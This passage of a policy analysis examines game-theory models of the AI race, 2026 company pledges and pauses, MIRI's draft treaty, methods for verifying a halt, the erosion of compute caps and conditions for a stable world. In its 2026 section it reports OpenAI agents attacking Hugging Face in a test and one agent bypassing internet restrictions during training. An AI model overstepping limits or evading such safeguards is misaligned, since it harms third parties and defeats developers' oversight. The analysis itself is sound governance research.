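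Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see losing control as highly damaging. They point to the 2023 open letter, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. It also bears more on how likely people think a catastrophe is than on how bad it would be, while the model fixes the likelihood at 15% and varies only the severity. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain summary of the paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that investment levels and political rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

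The model simplifies by assuming that each state chooses once, that everyone knows how bad a catastrophe would be, and that the contest ends when someone wins. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. The model also treats each country as a single actor, although a president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the national interest over 20.

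### Other ways to model the race

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published two models of competition between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work humans do.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a single prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would give both countries the fastest economic growth, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he counts the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which give the countries a shared interest in stopping the technology from spreading. The pessimistic results therefore come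 from versions of the game in which the countries have little to fear except each other. Shared danger could make cooperation possible, but the result does not predict that the countries will cooperate.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which exactly one of two identical countries develops AGI. The winner gets *A* and the loser gets *B*, but each country's payoff falls by *c* if either accelerates at the expense of safety. A country that stays careful while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and an assurance game if it is smaller.

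For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 points to the winner and 40 to the loser, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 60, or 18 points. If the expected harm from haste is 9 points, both countries accelerate. If it is 25, both can hold back, provided each trusts the other to do so. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the harm, because the example assumes that one accelerating country causes all of it and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that might change their results.

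They also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. In one case, accelerating gains 18 points and loses 9, for a net gain of 9. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as careful development earns one point more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, it has to earn nine points more. A country that would keep a deal while AGI looks distant may therefore break it when AGI seems close. This fits Aschenbrenner's worry about the period just before superintelligence better than his claim that the whole idea of a treaty is fanciful.

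Companies have less reason than states to fear conquest, so they may find restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the type they study. When it is high, keeping pace with safety knowledge is the only one of their two main strategies that is still an equilibrium. Both are possible at levels of danger in between.

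Suppose, for example, that each firm's profits grow by 20% a year when both race, and that safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. Racing then adds ten percentage points to annual profit growth compared with keeping pace with safety knowledge. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, both firms would earn more by keeping pace if racing brought an effective disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. The formula counts only the firms' lost profits, so an executive who also cared about the rest of humanity would slow down at a lower risk.

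Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier, but even very fast progress does not rule out a race. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide what it has built until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and so gains more by abandoning restraint. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

### Can a country race its way to security?

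People who favor racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this and argue that racing would then undermine the security it is meant to provide. If China expects an American project to make its nuclear deterrent useless, it has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers as much as their enemies if they lost control of it. Gaining such an advantage would require capabilities to grow extremely fast, which is when control is likely to be hardest. Even a controlled system would give a few people enormous power over their own country.

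Katzke and Futerman allow that a state may sometimes have reason to go ahead. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival would go ahead, but it would stop if an agreement brought the chance of China building the system below 10%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that imperfect verification would be enough for such an agreement because both sides have so much to gain from restraint.

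The chance of cheating that a state can tolerate depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's main illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks the chance of cheating is above 89%. In the illustrative game, that threshold was 56% at the middle level of risk and 15% when the danger was only just past the dividing line. Their confidence that states would need little enforcement seems justified only if the states think racing is very dangerous.

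Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments might reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead and both enter a war expecting to win. Some analysts doubt that so much is at stake. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others expect espionage to wipe out any lead. If they are right, rivals have less reason to attack, but a country also has less reason to race.

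*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "cancellation effect" that could keep the threat of a shared catastrophe from deterring a race. If disaster would ruin both sides whoever moves first, it makes no difference when a country compares moving first with moving second. Countries may then race even though they expect to end up worse off. This reasoning is correct if the rival is certain to go ahead. In the illustrative game, when *p* and *q* are equal, a country facing a racing rival runs the same risk of disaster whatever it does, so it may as well try to win. But a country negotiating a mutual pause needs to compare racing with neither side racing, and the risk of disaster does not cancel in that comparison.

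A more serious difficulty is that the rival may not believe in the danger. Suppose the United States puts the risks at 20% and 30%, while China puts them at 5% and 10%. China would race whatever the United States did. Knowing this, the United States would also race, since it would expect −34 from racing and −42 from pausing. One sceptical government is enough to start a race that the other would have avoided. Inspections alone would not help, because they would only confirm that the sceptic was racing. The governments would first need to agree more closely about the risk. Katzke and Futerman simply assume that states are rational and well informed about what superintelligence could do.

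The rival may not be racing. President Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, the United States is choosing between racing alone and not racing. At a 20% risk, racing alone leaves it 10 points worse off and may also provoke the race it fears. In 2025, however, the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. An American government that wanted to pause would still have to ask whether China would start racing if the leading country stopped.

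### What companies and governments did in 2026

The events of 2026 offer a partial test of these theories. In an assurance game, one would expect companies and governments to say that they would slow down if others did, and then to do so once they had good evidence that the others would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, they might say the same things, because pledges are easy to make, but they would keep racing. It is therefore important to distinguish pledges from pauses that companies carried out and from enforceable agreements.

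In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company willing to slow down but not to fall behind would behave this way. The policy also resembles the cautious strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader waits and a follower races to catch up. But such a policy doesn't restrain anyone when the leading companies are close together, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

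In June Anthropic called for an option to slow AI development in a way that others could verify, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Employees of AI companies then took up the idea in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Without promising to stop, Anthropic and the signatories asked for the means to make a conditional promise credible, which is what people in an assurance game ought to want.

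Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went a little further. It proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This is a small example of one company's restraint encouraging another's, but it concerned oversight and did not oblige either company to develop AI more slowly. Critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. A company seeking that protection would make the same public statements as one that really feared catastrophe.

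OpenAI has also slowed some of its own work. In August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In September, one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

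These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work without first getting a promise from its rivals. But they do not show that pausing is the dominant strategy in the larger race. An AI model that breaks into other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and embarrassment. The developer alone suffers these consequences, so it has reason to avoid them whatever its competitors do. The theoretical models concern a catastrophe that would harm everyone. A company might stop for weeks to repair a dangerous system and still refuse to give up a year's lead to reduce the risk of such a catastrophe.

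The training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November was less clearly a response to an accident. But if Lifland is right that it sets progress back only a few days, a company could accept it even if racing were the dominant strategy, and might gain some goodwill with governments and employees. The announcement is better evidence that a frontier company can set its own pace than that it would accept a serious loss.

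The White House accord of 29 September had more signatories but was no more binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit explains in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It also does not commit any company to slow down. Auditors could still matter later, because companies that want to coordinate need a trustworthy source of information about one another. Fudenberg and Koh's result on secrecy suggests that such a source would be worth having even without a limit on speed.

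Progress was slower still between the two governments that matter most. In June the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign" of an American–Chinese agreement on AI arms control. In September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such talks could help with the problem of the sceptical rival, since governments that compare evidence may come to similar views about the danger. But neither country has bound itself to slow down.

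The record fits both an assurance game in which the players have little assurance so far and a prisoner's dilemma in which companies praise restraint and practise it when they give up little by doing so. A much stronger test would be whether a company or government accepted a limit that required a real sacrifice, once its rival had accepted the same limit and each could verify the other's compliance. Whether that happens may depend on the cost of monitoring. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), halving that cost lets two countries sustain cooperation for almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents cooperation from the start.

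## How could a halt be checked and enforced, and how would it wear out?

Even if two governments would both rather pause than race, each needs a way to see what the other is doing. The most detailed attempt to design one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full treaty, with commentary on each article. They describe its numbers as best guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

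### MIRI's draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only when all its members agree. A technical body would do the daily work. Other countries would have a reason to join, since only members could own or buy AI chips in large numbers. Scher and colleagues think almost every country has to join eventually. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

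The limits on training are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. The H100 in the table is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
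| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

Some existing models used more training compute than the ban would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Training runs in the middle band would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first check that the code used only methods from an approved list.

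Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and chips whose use nobody could verify would stay switched off. The deadline looks optimistic, because in a separate timetable Scher and colleagues expect countries to register clusters of 10,000 H100s on the first day and clusters of 100 by about day 100, but the smallest clusters only in the second year.

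A government that suspected another country could demand an explanation within five days and then request a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have 24 hours to open the site and would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But each inspection would need the Council's unanimous approval, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. Scher and colleagues expect national intelligence services to partly make up for this. Refusing an inspection would also look suspicious, though the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building.

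Penalties for violations begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that never signed. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the threat of attack is believable against a small country but much less so between the United States and China, on whom the treaty mainly depends.

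The agreement has no end date. Members would review it every three years and might lift the restrictions, perhaps after decades, once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and broadly agreed on which methods work. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, a condition that appears to have no real precedent. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to meet that condition, so the clause might provide only a warning.

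### The ability to stop and the decision to stop

The Off Switch that Barnett and Scher ask for would require governments to know where the important chips are, be able to tell what those chips are doing, have the legal power to shut them down and have an emergency plan. A halt is the decision to use the switch. In MIRI's treaty, the chip register and the inspectors are part of the switch, while the training cap and the research ban are part of the halt.

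More people can support a switch than a halt. Someone who thinks AI systems are very unlikely to escape human control may still want governments to be able to stop terrorists from using a dangerous model. A switch also gives up fewer of AI's benefits, because companies could keep developing new models until somebody used the switch. Barnett and Scher say that having a switch should be uncontroversial. That seems too hopeful, since even an unused switch requires foreign inspectors in private data centres, and companies may reasonably fear that governments will use it.

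Parts of the switch take years to build, and it becomes less useful as AI improves. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty mainly to detect new training, because in August 2025 it wasn't clear that existing models could speed up AI research much by themselves. That assumption looks weaker now that METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. If existing models can do AI research, inspectors will also have to monitor how people use them, which is more intrusive and may be much harder.

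Governments have built very little of the switch so far. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* do not expect the American–Chinese talks to produce comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents before even the incident channel could work. Such reports would be useful, but a government could submit all of them without revealing where its chips are.

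### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys verification methods, assuming that a well-funded government is trying to cheat. Most of the methods need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart think countries could verify many kinds of agreement soon, because physical access to a data centre can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

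| Method | Usable now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Declarations, sales records, counting chips on site | Secure chips that report their own location |
| Data-centre inspection | Satellite images, power records, inspectors, cameras | Remote monitoring that a state could not defeat |
| Workload checks | Switching chips off; limiting the connections between them, with minor changes | Rerunning samples of work on computers both sides trust; secure processors added to chips |
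| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Interviews, spying, confidential reporting | Stronger legal protection and asylum |

Chip accounting is possible because so few companies make the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one type of machine needed to produce them. China's own chip industry makes this control less complete. Inspectors would also have to find chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours.

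Large data centres are hard to hide. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to map the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear facilities on a large scale, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

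Workload checks are harder, because the same building can hold chips that answer customers' questions or chips that train a new model. An operator could log all its work and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a banned run. Inspectors would then have to confirm the log was accurate. They could rerun a sample of the work, but only on computers that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A simpler method is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips, because with current methods training a large model needs a lot of this traffic and answering text questions needs little. Secure processors fitted to existing chips could give better evidence, and Scher and Thiergart think one version might take less than two years to design and test.

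Whistleblowers can reveal what no instrument would detect. A large secret project needs many workers, and some of them may be afraid of what they are building. MIRI's treaty would protect informants and offer asylum to them and their families. These protections would help less in a country whose citizens could not easily leave or contact an inspector.

Technical studies cover only part of the problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor and control AI hardware, leaves out consumer graphics chips, as well as legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes. Those disputes may determine whether governments let inspectors in, and consumer chips will matter more as training becomes cheaper.

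### Why a fixed limit wears out

The treaty limits computation, but the danger comes from what a model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. At the historical rate Scher and colleagues use, the number needed falls by a factor of three each year, so after five years a given amount of computation would achieve what takes 3⁵, or 243, times as much today. A legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then produce a model that would now need about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods became six times more efficient each year, the factor after five years would be 6⁵, or 7,776.

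The effect on small computers is just as large. Sixteen H100s, which anyone could own without inspection, would now take two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. After five years of threefold annual improvements, they could produce an equally capable model in three days. With sixfold annual improvements, they could do it in a little over two hours.

The technical body could keep lowering the limits. But *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that controls on compute would probably no longer work if a single consumer graphics chip became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

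A halt would become harder to sustain as chips became more numerous and powerful. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly breaks the agreement catches up with the frozen frontier sooner and leaves its rival less time to respond. In one example, the two countries can sustain cooperation only until month 18.9. MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent this by banning research into better AI chips and letting the Council limit how many chips factories make.

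### How fast would methods improve during a halt?

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) brings several together. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year (95% confidence interval about 1.8 to 6.4). Another, based on the falling cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, is 3.2 times a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). Six times a year is near the top of both ranges.

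*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a rate of about 3.5 times a year from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The estimate includes improvements made after a model's initial training, but a key number in it comes from only two families of models. A rough comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a range of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but it uses too little data to be reliable.

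All these estimates cover a period when the computation used to train notable models was rising about fourfold a year and companies were hiring more researchers. A halt would remove many of the large experiments that show which ideas work, and investors would have less reason to pay for new ones.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. It estimates that methods improved by a factor of about 2.1 a year and attributes 88% of the gains (measured on a logarithmic scale) to changes that help more as training runs get larger. If runs stopped growing and only the other 12% continued at the old pace, methods would improve by about 9% a year.

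The next table shows what these rates would mean for a fixed cap. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, so the last column uses an assumed figure of 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, a thousand times the cap.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective training after 5 years | After 10 years | Time until the cap permits the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 times | 80 years |
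| 2.1 times | 41 times | 1,668 times | 9.3 years |
| 3 times | 243 times | 59,049 times | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 60 million times | 3.9 years |

The top row is probably too hopeful. It extrapolates from one study of initial training and ignores later stages of training, which have become more important. It also assumes that nobody finds a very different approach and that existing AI systems don't speed up the research. Even so, a halt that stopped training runs from growing would probably slow progress a lot, so the historical rate of threefold a year is too pessimistic as a forecast for a well-enforced halt. It remains a sensible rate to plan for until there is evidence of a slowdown.

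### Should research stop too?

Scher and colleagues think that limiting computation is not enough. Their treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of more efficient AI chips. No one could fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

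Progress can come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at once. Such a discovery might come with little warning, and it could not be taken back once published. A new approach might also need far fewer chips than today's methods. Scher and colleagues add that if research continues, governments may eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. A research ban would restrict the work of some thousands of specialists in order to avoid that wider monitoring.

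*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check such a ban. Inspection is easier because researchers need compute to test ideas and few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and the group critical to frontier work may number only in the hundreds. Officials could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But if AI systems take over more of the research, there will be fewer people to interview and less to learn from them.

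The AI Futures Project's 2026 plan takes almost the opposite approach. It would regulate very large computing clusters and make AI research fully public. Companies would have less reason to race for discoveries they could not keep to themselves, and everyone could see how quickly methods were improving. Critics reply that the next breakthrough would also be available to anyone who wanted to evade the controls. If most progress depends on scale, openness is fairly safe as long as large training runs remain under control. Openness would be riskier if a discovery worked well on a few chips, and past averages are a poor guide to how likely that is.

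The harm to liberty and science would be serious. The United States has tried something similar with nuclear secrets. Since 1946, the law has treated them as classified from the moment of their creation, even if a private citizen works them out. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy is constitutional.

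Efficient AI has many more civilian uses than bomb design. A graduate student who found a way to train language models with a tenth of the electricity might be breaking the law. Safety research could suffer too, because it often needs new training methods. Officials would decide which topics were dangerous, and some would be tempted to protect favoured companies or silence critics. The penalties could be severe. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

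Narrower rules would restrict less research. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA research that ruled out certain especially dangerous experiments while other work continued. AI researchers could likewise withhold the few results that would make large training runs unnecessary. They would have to recognise such results before publication and agree that they were dangerous, which many do not believe. A broad ban seems hard to justify for a halt of a year or two, because the limits would have little time to wear out. It becomes easier to justify if the halt is meant to last decades, or if efficiency keeps improving quickly after training runs stop growing.

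### Two precedents from arms control

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 is perhaps the closest precedent. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, to 6,000 deployed warheads each, so each had to retire more than 4,000. Missile sites were visible by satellite, the two sides exchanged the locations of their weapons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Cheating would also have gained little, since a few hidden missiles add almost nothing to an arsenal of thousands of warheads.

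North Korea shows that detection is not always enough. It had promised not to build nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Intelligence reports led the IAEA to demand a special inspection of its undeclared plutonium production. The government later left the treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its programme despite United Nations sanctions. A few bombs were worth far more to a weak and isolated government than an extra missile was to the Soviet Union.

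Large data centres are about as easy to detect as missile sites, but algorithms are harder to detect. The military value of a secret project, like the incentive to race, depends on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. A secret project would be worth even more to leaders who expected to control superintelligence than North Korea's first bomb was to its government. Inspections alone therefore can't sustain a halt, and governments would also need to remain convinced of the danger.

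States have sometimes left activities they could not check out of arms control treaties. The 1963 test ban stopped nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it allowed underground tests because these were hard to detect. A similar AI agreement would limit large training runs and leave most research alone. It would be easier to sign but would wear out sooner.

### Two, ten and fifty years

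Existing methods could probably support a two-year halt. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the effective compute available under the cap would grow only ninefold over that period, and at six times a year it would grow 36-fold. Governments could inspect the large data centres in person and switch off any chips whose use they couldn't verify, without a general ban on research. If Scher and colleagues are right about how far other countries lag behind, the United States and China could do most of this together. The cost of monitoring would still matter, because month 18.9 in *Agreements Have a Clock* falls within the two years.

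A ten-year halt is much more demanding. With the thousandfold margin in the table, it would last only if efficiency no more than about doubled each year. That is below most historical estimates, so the halt would have to slow research substantially. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take another two to five years to develop. Nearly every country able to make or buy AI chips would need to take part, and the agreement would have to survive at least two American presidential elections. Ten years is possible if officials can lower the limits quickly and delay the publication of major breakthroughs, but a government should not count on it before seeing how quickly progress slows.

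With the same margin, a fifty-year halt could survive efficiency gains of only about 15% a year. Hardware would also have to stop improving, and several generations of leaders would have to stay convinced. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. The NPT has lasted since 1970, yet India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons in that time. MIRI's treaty cannot tolerate even one such failure. For a 90% chance of avoiding any failure for fifty years, the annual chance of failure would have to stay at about 0.2%.

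Restrictions on training and research alone are unlikely to achieve that. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give other countries time to intervene. They left dismantling out of their treaty because it would also end the safe uses of AI chips. But it may be the only kind of halt with a reasonable chance of lasting fifty years.

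## What would make a world with advanced AI stable?

Even after a fifty-year halt, people would have to live with advanced AI for as long as civilisation lasted. Small yearly risks of catastrophe add up over such long periods, as the table shows.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

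A delay that leaves the yearly risk unchanged only postpones the problem. Suppose superintelligence would bring a lasting risk of 1% a year, and there is no risk before it arrives. Postponing it by ten years raises the chance of surviving the next century from 37% to 40%, but the first hundred years with superintelligence are as dangerous as before. Halving the yearly risk without any delay would raise the chance to 61%. A delay would have to last 50 years to have the same effect, and the lower yearly risk would also improve the chance of survival in later centuries.

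Convergence Analysis argues that any existential risk above a negligible level makes catastrophe almost certain, given enough time. This is true if the risk stays constant, but a risk that keeps falling can be survivable. If the risk starts at 1% a year and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 82%. So a new arrangement doesn't have to be extremely safe in its first year, as long as people can keep finding and fixing its faults.

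### Conditions for stability

An arrangement can fail in several ways, each of which suggests a condition for stability. Someone may suddenly become strong enough to overturn it, or may prepare to do so before anyone notices. A state may attack because it fears what a rival will do later. A small group may cause enormous damage without wanting to rule. Or the arrangement may be bad and impossible to change.

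In a stable world, no actor could suddenly gain a decisive advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that even a small lead could grow into such an advantage. On this view, once AI does the research that improves AI, the leader's systems improve faster than its rivals' and the gap widens. The leader could then use those systems to design cyberattacks that disable a rival's nuclear forces, or missile defences that stop any retaliation. For example, if the leader is three months ahead when AI makes research ten times faster, it makes two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace before its rival reaches the same point. But it may still need years to turn that progress into weapons, and its rival may steal the new methods in the meantime, so whether a lead of months is enough depends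 on much more than the speed of research.

The other parties must also detect violations early enough to respond. Barnett and Scher use "breakout time" for the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Before that time is up, the other parties have to detect the project, agree on a response and carry it out. If breakout takes 12 months and each of these steps takes three, they have three months to spare. Better AI can make such an arrangement unsafe before anyone breaks its rules. If it doubles the speed of a secret project, breakout takes six months and the response comes three months too late, even if inspections work as well as before.

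Defence has to keep up with attack, at least for weapons that many people could obtain. Suppose 1,000 groups can build a weapon capable of a global catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to use it in a given year. Some group will then try in about one year out of ten, and defences must stop 99% of the attempts to keep the yearly risk near 0.1%. If only ten groups can build one, the risk is that low even without defences. The world therefore needs either very good defences or very few groups with access to such weapons.

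People must also be able to correct errors because, as Convergence Analysis points out, the first safe arrangement is unlikely to be the best one available. This condition is the hardest to combine with the others, since whatever protects an arrangement from being overthrown also tends to make it hard to repair.

### Promises when power is shifting

The remaining condition is that promises stay credible as power shifts. In 1995 James Fearon examined why states fight wars when a deal would leave both better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't guarantee it will keep its promises once it is strong.

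Suppose states A and B share gains worth 100 a year for ten years. If they went to war now, each would have an even chance of taking all 1,000 and would lose 100 in the fighting, so each would expect 400. Sharing equally is better for both, since each would get 500. But A is building an AI system that will raise its chance of winning a war from 50% to 90% after the first year. B would then have only a 10% chance of winning the remaining 900, worth 90 on average, and would still lose 100 in the fighting. It would therefore do better not to fight even if A took everything. The most A can give B before then is the first year's 100, so B does better to attack now, when it can expect 400.

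A may sincerely intend to keep sharing, but B cannot force it to. Now suppose that A's chance of winning rises by five percentage points a year and takes eight years to reach 90%. A can then keep the peace through yearly transfers. It could give B 95 of the first year's gains, 85 of the second year's, and less each year after that, and B would never gain by fighting.

Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have seen such shifts in power as a cause of war. An intelligence explosion would be especially dangerous because power could shift so quickly. Slowing AI development would therefore help with the commitment problem even if it did nothing for alignment. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AI could enable countries to make binding commitments, which might remedy the problem. For example, two states might hand enforcement of a treaty to an AI system that neither could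 switch off, though both would have to trust that system a great deal.

### Four possible end states

The table compares four possible end states on these conditions. The entries are rough judgements and assume that alignment has gone well enough for people to remain in charge.

| | One dominant state | Coalition with overriding force | Several balanced powers | Widely spread defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
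| No sudden decisive advantage | Met once the state has won | Met if no member can seize the shared force | Only if leads stay small | Only if defences also work against the leader |
| Violations seen in time | Likely | Likely, if members accept inspection | Difficult, since rivals hide their work | Still needed for the worst weapons |
| Promises stay credible | Weak | Good if no member controls enforcement | Weak if power shifts fast | Matters less |
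| Defence keeps up | Matters less if the state can stop weapons programmes | Same as for one state | Deterrence works on states, but not on terrorists | Everything depends on it |
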